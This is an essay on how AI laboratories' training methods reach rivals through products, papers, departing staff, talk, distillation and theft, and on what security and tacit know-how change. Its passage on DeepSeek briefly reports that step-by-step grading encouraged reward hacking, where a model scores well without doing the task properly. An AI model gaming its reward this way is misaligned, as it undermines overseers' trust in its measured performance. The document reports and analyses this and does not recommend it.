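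A rival laboratory that had never heard of GRPO could have got similar results with PPO, a well-known algorithm, if it had the patience to tune it and enough chips to run it. A longer version of the R1 paper compares the two on maths problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the usual default of 0.95, but came close when DeepSeek changed that setting to 1.0. PPO also needs more computing power.

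### What the R1 paper left out

The January 2025 paper explains the method but gives few of the settings. It uses the symbols *ε* and *β* without giving their values. DeepSeek didn't give the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, or describe the questions it used for reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues found out how much this mattered. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a freely available Alibaba model on which DeepSeek had run a side experiment. DeepSeek had trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and scored 47% on AIME 2024. With plain GRPO, the ByteDance team got only 30%. They concluded that DeepSeek had probably omitted critical details, and wrote that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both "concealed" key parts of their methods. They then looked for what was going wrong and fixed the problems one at a time:

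| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 | +1 |
| Drop all-right and all-wrong groups | 50 | +8 |
| *DeepSeek's own run, for comparison* | *47* | |

The first fix concerns answers that run past the maximum length. By default, the software cuts off such an answer and penalises it as a failure, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point, which gives the model a confusing signal. The team first tried leaving these answers out of training. They later added a penalty that starts when an answer passes 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments) and rises to its maximum at 20,480.

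The clipping problem is more subtle. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a 1% chance of appearing can rise only to 1.2% in one round, whereas a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Training therefore keeps reinforcing likely tokens, and the model rarely produces unlikely ones, until its answers to a question are nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

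Plain GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers. As a result, a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. The model learns too little from good long arguments and isn't penalized enough for long stretches of gibberish. Giving every token equal weight added only one point, but the team says it made training more stable.

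The biggest gain came from replacing groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. As a model improves, it gets more questions right every time, so it learns nothing from a growing share of each training batch. The team's program discards these groups and keeps generating answers until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. Anyone who worked through the GRPO formula could have predicted that the discarded groups would be useless, but how much they mattered in practice was harder to predict.

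The table shows what each fix added to the ones before it, so the gains might look different in another order. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek used the same fixes. Part of the original 17-point gap may instead have come from the maths problems, because the ByteDance team had to build its own set of 17,000. The team rewrote them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program could check reliably. If the answer to a problem was 11 − 2√6, the team changed the question so that the answer was the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

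The team also did not reproduce R1 itself. It scored 50% with the small model, beating DeepSeek's own experiment on that model in half as many training steps, but R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek had got the same small model to 72.6% just by fine-tuning it on R1's outputs. The claim that many others had struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results is also weaker than it looks, because two of the seven works that Yu and colleagues cite for it date from 2024, before R1 existed.

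DeepSeek later filled in many of the gaps itself. The longer version of its paper gives the settings for the small-model run, including a learning rate of 0.000002, a *β* of 0.001 and 16 answers per question. The ByteDance team had already chosen 16 answers per question and a learning rate half as large. Both groups had also found that the drift penalty holds the model near its starting point, while long training has to move it far away. DeepSeek solved this by replacing the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, and ByteDance solved it by removing the penalty entirely.

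This gives a rough estimate of how long rivals take to turn a description into a working method, which can't be worked out from capability lags. ByteDance's team had a detailed paper but not the settings, and needed about two months. That short time suggests that the missing settings had little value as a long-term secret. But ByteDance is a rich company with experienced engineers. A university group without the computing power to run the same experiments would probably have taken longer, at least until the ByteDance team published its code.

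The settings DeepSeek omitted hardly matter to an overseer, who can learn much more from what it disclosed. The January paper shows that R1's training put direct pressure on the chain of thought, through the language reward and through the harmlessness training, which judged the reasoning as well as the final answer. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. In the longer version, DeepSeek adds that it had people and another model rewrite the early examples in a natural first-person style, and warns that such text may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Knowing all this would not necessarily have raised a competitor's score above 30%.

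### Whether o1 is a typical case

o1 was an unusually hard secret to keep. The main idea was visible in the product, and competitors could test it on maths problems with known answers, where a short program does the marking.

Testing the method was also cheap. In its longer paper, DeepSeek puts the training that turned V3 into R1-Zero and R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which PJ Media cites, gives 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip for the base model. The reasoning training therefore added about 5% to the cost of training the base model. Finding the method cost more than this, since DeepSeek's total leaves out failed approaches and preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but it was still a small financial risk for a company that already had a strong base model.

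Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, including its base model. Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. The comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek found a method ten times as efficient, because the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If so, the gap is mostly between the two base models and is little evidence of how either company taught its model to reason.

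The compute-optimal scaling laws behind the "Chinchilla" finding would probably stay secret for longer than the idea behind o1. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between network size and training data, and a chatbot's users can't see how its maker divided it. To discover the laws, a laboratory has to train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and compare the results.

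Yet Buck reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them. He doesn't say how long before, or how they knew. They may have run the experiments themselves, since any company about to spend a fortune on one training run has a strong reason to work out how to spend it well. Critics of secrecy can fairly say that even a nearly invisible insight had reached at least two leading laboratories before publication, though defenders can reply that the rest of the field, as far as we know, had to wait for DeepMind's paper.

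Buck says the scaling laws would have helped him predict AI progress, but he learned of them later than the companies' own staff did. In this case, secrecy seems to have worked better against outside safety researchers than against the leading competitors.

Negative results are even harder to see from outside. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff had a big lead in learning that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks wouldn't by itself produce massive gains. Competitors can't infer this from a product, because companies don't sell methods that failed. They have to repeat the experiments or wait for someone to tell them the results. DeepSeek was therefore quite generous to describe its own failures. For example, it explained that grading every step of an argument had encouraged *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly.

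These examples are also a biased sample. We know about o1's method and the scaling laws because they became public. If a laboratory has kept a technique secret for five years, it won't appear in any list of methods that spread. The o1 case is evidence that important methods sometimes spread quickly, but not that most do.

Methods published in full have continued to spread easily since R1, though not everyone has switched to the newer variants. *Reasoning Curriculum* (October 2025) uses ByteDance's version of the algorithm, including the filter for all-right and all-wrong groups. *AgentMath* (December 2025) adopts the higher clipping limit and drops the drift penalty, but its formula still averages within each answer first. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still presents GRPO in its original form, with the drift penalty. Researchers are also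 still working out why these variants behave as they do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which appeared more than two years after people began using the formula, traces the differences between three of them to how they treat the standard deviation within a group.

DeepSeek itself has become less forthcoming. Its technical paper for V4, released in April 2026, gave no estimate of the training cost, a number DeepSeek had been eager to advertise the year before. DeepSeek's own tests still put V4 only slightly behind the leading American models of three to six months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek’s new model has been met with a shrug*.

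Leading laboratories may also reveal less through their products than OpenAI did with o1. Buck expects them to sell more finished tools, such as research assistants and coding agents, which make it harder for users to tell what the underlying model is doing. A competitor who sees only a completed report or a working program learns much less than one who saw o1 pause to reason before answering. If he is right, the next important method could take longer than four months to spread after release, and outside overseers would be even less likely to work it out themselves.

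## The routes by which methods leave a laboratory

OpenAI's rivals learned about reasoning models from a product they could use themselves. Methods also leave laboratories through published papers, staff who change jobs, conversation, distillation and theft. A laboratory can close some of these routes fairly easily and others hardly at all. This matters because the first premise of the argument against secrecy is that key methods reach rivals within months *whatever a laboratory does*.

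### Products and papers

A product shows rivals that something is possible and sometimes roughly how it works, depending on the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no obvious trace. Architecture is somewhere in between, because outsiders can infer parts of it from a model's test results, outputs and speed. The best evidence for this route is that others came close to matching o1 and AlphaFold 2 within months. To close this route, a laboratory has to keep the model to itself, as OpenAI did with Q*, and go without the revenue.

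A detailed paper can take a rival from an outline to a working method, and every competitor gets it on the same day. But a laboratory decides what its own staff publish, and at least one has become stricter. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish both commercially valuable techniques and work that might expose weaknesses in the company's products. An overseer would probably care more about those weaknesses than a competitor would, so a policy aimed at rivals also kept useful information from overseers. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

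Rivals needed about four months to match o1 once they could use it, so they would learn little from a paper published six months after a product like that. A six-month embargo could preserve a real lead if the method doesn't show in the product. DeepMind evidently thought the delay was worth having, which is evidence against the claim that secrecy has no value. But it was also willing to publish these secrets after six months, which suggests that it didn't expect them to stay valuable for long. The papers DeepMind never released would be better evidence, but outsiders can't count them.

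One company's policy doesn't show that the whole industry publishes less. The popularity of open releases seems to rise and fall. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. An open-weight release reveals a model's architecture to anyone who downloads it, but not necessarily the data or the order of training steps.

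### Staff who change employer

A researcher who moves to a rival can bring the outline of a method, the settings that worked and knowledge of what failed. Unlike a paper, the researcher can also help the new employer when the method doesn't work at first. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that algorithmic secrets are often only a few sentences long and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads between companies and countries.

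Researchers and engineers often move between the leading laboratories. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies, and shared its results with Nolan. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Sometimes several members of a team move to the same company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure. Researchers may also change jobs with almost no gap. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded,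 and was reported to be rejoining OpenAI only days later.

People tend to move towards some laboratories more than others, and the laboratory that gains most from this route is probably the one where most people want to work. By Zeki's count, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and engineering roles for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune (2025) reported similar, earlier figures from the investment firm SignalFire. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

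Chinese laboratories gain less from researchers changing employers. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Methods therefore probably spread faster among leading American laboratories than from them to China. Data on how far Chinese open-weight models lag in capability can't confirm this, because they don't measure how quickly methods spread from OpenAI to Anthropic.

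We have good evidence that people move between laboratories, but much weaker evidence about which methods they take with them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes frontier AI as a small, dense network of people, and traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain. This history is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular secret was passed on.

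A much larger dataset has the same problem. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of firms that received the most AI workers took 55.8% of these moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Firms more central to this network also had a higher market value the following year, by about 2.3% for each standard deviation of centrality, after controlling for the size of their AI workforce. New staff may have brought valuable knowledge, or promising firms may have attracted both good workers and investors. The data also include AI jobs at companies such as Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, and they end in 2022, before most of the methods now in dispute existed.

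### What the law does about departing staff

Many employers try to slow this route with non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code makes almost all such clauses void, with narrow exceptions such as for the sale of a company. Fortune mentions strict non-competes as a way AI companies try to keep researchers, but they are of little use for staff in San Francisco. They can work in some other places, such as London, where DeepMind is based.

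Californian laboratories can still rely on trade-secret law, which forbids people to take or use secrets but lets them use their general skills in a new job. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted to stealing secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. The following month it filed a trade-secret suit against OpenAI itself.

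The suit against OpenAI has failed twice. According to NC Lawyers Weekly (2026), the judge dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that former xAI staff had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. xAI then revised the suit, adding allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge dismissed the revised suit on 15 June and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. She held that asking candidates about their past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that if the suit were allowed, any employer who asked might face a lawsuit. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

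None of this shows that xAI's methods stayed at xAI. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable. A legal analysis on Mondaq says courts in this region want specific allegations that a company used a secret, and won't infer use just because staff moved to similar jobs. Even if xAI had made such allegations, it would have had to prove them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the problem of how it could have done so. A finished model doesn't come with a record of the methods used to make it, and a rival can always claim that it found a method independently.

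The law may still change. Apple has also sued OpenAI, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, both cases raise the question of when hiring aggressively from a competitor amounts to taking its secrets. For now, a laboratory in California has some recourse if a departing researcher takes files, but very little if the researcher simply remembers the methods.

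### Informal talk

Researchers can pass on what they know without changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in their workshop thought even transformative insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. When analysing the discussions, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated insights as ideas that someone could explain in a 30-minute call, including knowledge of what doesn't work.

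A short conversation can't convey a whole training recipe, but it might convey the outline of one method or a hint about which of several ideas is worth trying. Such a hint could save months of experiments for a laboratory with good engineers and a long list of untested ideas. It would be much less useful to a laboratory without the computing power to follow it up.

Talk is probably the fastest route, and the hardest to study because people don't record what they let slip. The evidence is mostly what insiders and security experts say happens, such as Buck's account of the occasional leaks he hears and the rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models in two weeks. It is enough to show that some secrets leave through talk, but not to estimate what share.

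A laboratory can train its staff to be careful, but this goes against the habits of a field that developed through open discussion. The RAND team also points out that researchers may not know which technical details are secret and which they could publish.

### Distillation

A model trained by distillation picks up some of a stronger model's abilities, but its developer doesn't learn how the stronger model got them. A laboratory could keep all its training methods secret and still lose much of its lead this way.

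DeepSeek's own use of the technique gives a rough idea of how much ability it transfers. The company trained several of Alibaba's freely available Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, with the results below. "Active parameters" are the weights a model uses for each piece of text. AIME and MATH are sets of maths problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
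|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student comes within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest does well on MATH, but its 33.8% on GPQA isn't far above the 25% it would get by guessing among four answers. Epoch AI, which compiled the figures, concludes that distillation works less well as the student gets smaller, and that distilled models may do worse in general than their benchmark scores suggest. The table leaves out the students' scores before DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs, so it doesn't show how much of their ability came from R1.

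The largest student's AIME score is also well above the 47% and 50% that DeepSeek and ByteDance got from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. So a developer with a model of this size would have gained more from R1's answers than from the method that produced R1.

Distillation reveals a little about the recipe. Toner notes that developers now use it mainly to generate training data, and suggests it might let them recreate some of a competitor's. But she says nobody can steal a whole model this way. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer still has to do the rest. Epoch's article similarly says that distillation is usually not enough to teach a model to reason, which also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, with practice tasks and the software to run them.

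The main public evidence that rivals do this on a large scale comes from an accuser. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post from February, says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges, which targeted reasoning. In some of them Claude graded answers, so that it could provide the reward for reinforcement learning.
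- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis and using tools and computers, among other things. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- MiniMax had over 13 million, on coding and the use of tools.

Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A competitor can start copying a new model within a day, but training its own model on what it collects takes longer.

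Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic identified the companies largely from its own records, though it says industry partners corroborated some of its findings. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It has long supported limits on chip exports, and in the post it defends them by arguing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, and cites similar reports from OpenAI and Google. But she told the senators that the importance of distillation isn't clear from public information, and that it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. Chinese researchers also have good ideas of their own, and American laboratories lose secrets in other ways.

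Anthropic's numbers fit Toner's caution in DeepSeek's case. Epoch AI says about four billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1 into another model. To reach that total, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have needed to average about 27,000 tokens each, the length of a short book. But Epoch also cites an estimate that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic could count only what it detected, so the real totals may be higher.

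Epoch's author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. That would support the critics' view that a leader's advantage is short-lived, but not their claim that methods spread. It would also give laboratories a reason to restrict access to their best models, which would slow distillation even if they guarded their training methods no differently.

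### Theft

Toner lists three known thefts from AI companies, and only one clearly involved algorithmic secrets. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was convicted in January 2026 of taking large amounts of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

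A thief can take an entire recipe at once, including the code and the settings, but we usually don't know what happens afterwards. We can't tell from Toner's list whether the information from OpenAI ever helped a competitor train a model. The list is also bound to be incomplete, since victims don't notice the most successful thefts. We can be confident that theft happens, but not that it explains much of the spread of methods.

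### Why valuable insights can be easy to carry

The routes overlap, and a single recipe can leave by several of them. It may exist as code, as internal documents and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and each of these is exposed in a different way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties:

- *Size*: how much information it takes to convey. A tuning trick may need a few sentences, while a custom training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code.
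- *Access*: how many people need it to do their jobs.
- *Medium*: where it exists, for instance in code, slides, weights or someone's head.
- *Observability*: whether outsiders can detect it from how the system behaves.
- *Transferability*: how easily it works with other models, chips or tasks.
- *Shelf life*: how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

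Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it.

The RAND team sees no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how complicated it is, so a valuable insight may be easy to steal. Its example is the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Attention transformed the field, yet a researcher could explain it in a conversation.

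The Chinchilla finding is similar. It took many experiments to discover, but the practical conclusion is little more than "use more data and a smaller network". Someone who heard that sentence could skip most of the experiments, so a laboratory that guards only a few big files can still lose findings like this one. But an insight that is easy to explain may also be easy for a rival to discover, in which case a leak does the laboratory less harm than it seems.

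RAND based its assessment of the threats partly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended in person and ten remotely. They judged which kinds of attack were feasible for five classes of adversary, and the RAND team combined their judgements into scores. The weakest adversary was roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest was a state operation with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts rated routes that rely on people as highly feasible for every class, even the weakest.

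The experts judged whether leaks were feasible, not how often they happen. Most of them worked in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so they were well placed to judge whether an amateur could get a secret out of a laboratory, but perhaps less so to judge whether a competitor could use it.

### What better security would change

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a laboratory can still make real improvements in protecting its methods at each of five levels of security. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The budgets below are the most that each class of attacker might spend on one operation.

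| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's budget | Typical measures | Burden on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Stronger logins, encrypted disks | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Low |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
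| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Severe |

The RAND team thinks many developers may already have the first two levels in place. It thinks an ordinary company could reach the third, since defence contractors already work in a similar way. The fourth and fifth might need government help and years of preparation. Even for the fifth, the team claims only that it could "plausibly" stop most of the operations it is meant for.

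These levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by comparing how many secrets leak from laboratories at each level. The experts largely agreed about the basic measures but disagreed about the expensive ones. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would cost a lot, but they differed on whether the secrets were worth protecting at that price.

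Still, the framework makes it hard to defend the claim that methods will spread whatever a laboratory does. Better security should reduce theft and careless talk, and a laboratory can publish less. But these measures do nothing about what rivals can infer from a product, and little about distillation by paying customers. They also can't make people stay, and secrecy might even encourage some to leave. Nolan quotes Zeki's founder as saying that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. The firm's researchers think those rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. Current and former staff also blamed low morale and rivals' generous offers, so the rules may have played only a small part.

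Publishing matters to researchers' careers as well as to their pride. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A laboratory that forbids publication therefore hides its researchers from competing recruiters as well as hiding its methods, but it also makes those researchers give up a career advantage.

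Dividing the work into compartments is the main way to limit what a departing researcher can take. RAND's fourth level aims to prevent any single insider from getting a complete set of insights. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict compartments would probably slow the research that produces the secrets.

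## Know-how that stays inside one laboratory

A departing researcher can explain the Chinchilla finding in a sentence, but some of what a laboratory knows is much harder to carry out of the door. At least five kinds of knowledge could stay in one place for years:

- *Tacit skill*: for instance, knowing whether a training run that looks wrong will recover or needs stopping.
- *Data mixtures*: which texts and tasks a model trains on, in what proportions and order.
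- *Infrastructure*: the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one model, often written for the laboratory's own machines.
- *Knowledge of what failed*: the experiments that a rival would otherwise have to repeat.
- *Methods that pay off only at large scale*: techniques that do little for a small model and a lot for a huge one.

Rivals lack these things for different reasons. They can't see a competitor's data mixture or its failed experiments, so these stay secret until someone reveals them. Skill and infrastructure are hard to move even when nobody is hiding them. A rival may understand a large-scale method but lack the chips to use it. So hiding documents protects data mixtures and records of failure much more than it protects the rest.

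### Lasers, crystals and bombs

The classic evidence on tacit knowledge comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of a new gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran it in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

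Collins, a sociologist, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on people from one.

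Some of this was concealment. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." But often the people with a working laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another found electrodes like that impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A fifth built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

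One detail in the same paper supports critics of secrecy. A British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians did. The Canadians had it by autumn 1968 but announced nothing until 1970, so the other two seem to have built it largely by themselves, while the original was still classified.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long sapphire crystals ring after a blow, a quantity called Q, and reported values of up to 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody in the West could measure a value above roughly 50 million. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still did not succeed. He returned in 1999, and after another week, including 90 hours in the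 laboratory, they measured a value above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since Western physicists also had weak ties to Russian science and suspected that the Russian crystals might be special.

Collins sorts what people pass on by personal contact into five kinds. An expert may hide a trick on purpose, fail to realise that the other person needs telling, be able to show something but not describe it, or do something important without noticing. The fifth kind covers abilities people have without knowing how they do it, like speaking grammatically. Collins finds deliberate concealment the least interesting of the five, but it is the only one that a company's secrecy policy directly controls.

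MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Later generations would have to reinvent them, because some of the necessary knowledge is tacit and can't be learned from documents alone.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's best example, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists set out simply to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They say Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.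 The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium after a ruinous war, so a lack of know-how doesn't account for all four years.

A version of the study in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) gives three reasons not to push the argument too far. Newcomers can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is, they can gain some of the same skills from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work, and there may be simpler ways to build a crude working bomb.

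### From lasers to language models

All three caveats apply to AI, probably more strongly. Every competitor learned from o1 that long reasoning was worth training for. Engineers can practise on freely available models, and a laboratory without GRPO could have made do with PPO.

Some of the laser story also applies to AI training. ByteDance's engineers couldn't at first match DeepSeek's results from its paper alone, but they closed the gap in about two months by experiment and, as far as outsiders know, without visiting DeepSeek. In Collins's study, by contrast, everyone who tried to build the laser from written sources alone failed.

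Software, unlike a laser, can be copied exactly. Each laser builder had to make new electrodes and hope they were good enough, whereas someone with a laboratory's code, data and settings could rerun its training closely on similar chips. The computer can also record every setting, including ones nobody thought important, so much of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge ends up in a file. An engineer can also try a change on a small model and get a score quickly. Tacit skill probably matters most for the largest training runs, which are expensive and take months, so very few people have had much practice with them.

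This weakens the defenders' case in one respect, because showing an overseer documents doesn't give away a skill that no document conveys. The risk comes from people who work alongside the staff, and even they may not pass the skill on well. Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, according to the web page *Collins*, reports that nobody built the laser when their informant was only a "middle man".

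### Measuring the "secret sauce"

These studies show that know-how can last, but not how much of it AI companies have. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure it. The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked why some score better than others on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their equation is

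ln(*yᵢ* / (1 − *yᵢ*)) = *β*₀ + *β_c* log₁₀(*cᵢ*) + *δₜ* + *νⱼ* + *εᵢ*.

Here *yᵢ* is model *i*'s score, corrected for lucky guesses, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The first term on the right is a constant. The rest are the four things that might explain the score:

- *Scale*: *cᵢ* is the computing power used in training, which the researchers estimate as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens of training text.
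- *Shared progress*: *δₜ* is the same for every model released in period *t*, so it captures improvements that the whole field enjoyed. There are three periods, of nine to twelve months each.
- *Developer effect*: *νⱼ* is the same for every model from developer *j*. This is the "secret sauce".
- *Model effect*: *εᵢ* is whatever is left over for that one model.

Mertens and colleagues estimate *β_c* at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For a model that scores 50%, this means going up to about 69%. Any other effect converts into an equivalent amount of compute by the formula

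*M* = 10^(effect / 0.79).

Microsoft's developer effect, for example, is 1.41. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.78, and 10 to the power of 1.78 is about 60. So a Microsoft model scores as well as a small developer's model trained with 60 times the compute. The same calculation converts the shared progress of 0.69 to a factor of 7.5.

| Component | Share of the differences in scores | Size |
|---|---|---|
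| Scale | 32% (45% among the ten major developers) | Compute varies 1,321-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Shared progress | 3–10%, depending on the sample | Worth 7.5 times the compute |
| Developer effect | 14–34%, depending on the sample | Worth up to about 61 times the compute |
| Model effect | 32–47%, depending on the sample | Worth 41 times the compute between the 10th and 90th percentiles |

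At the top of the range, compute matters much more. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to scale. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own model effect subtracted 1.3. By this account, OpenAI's know-how gave it an advantage over Meta equivalent to only a little more than doubling the compute.

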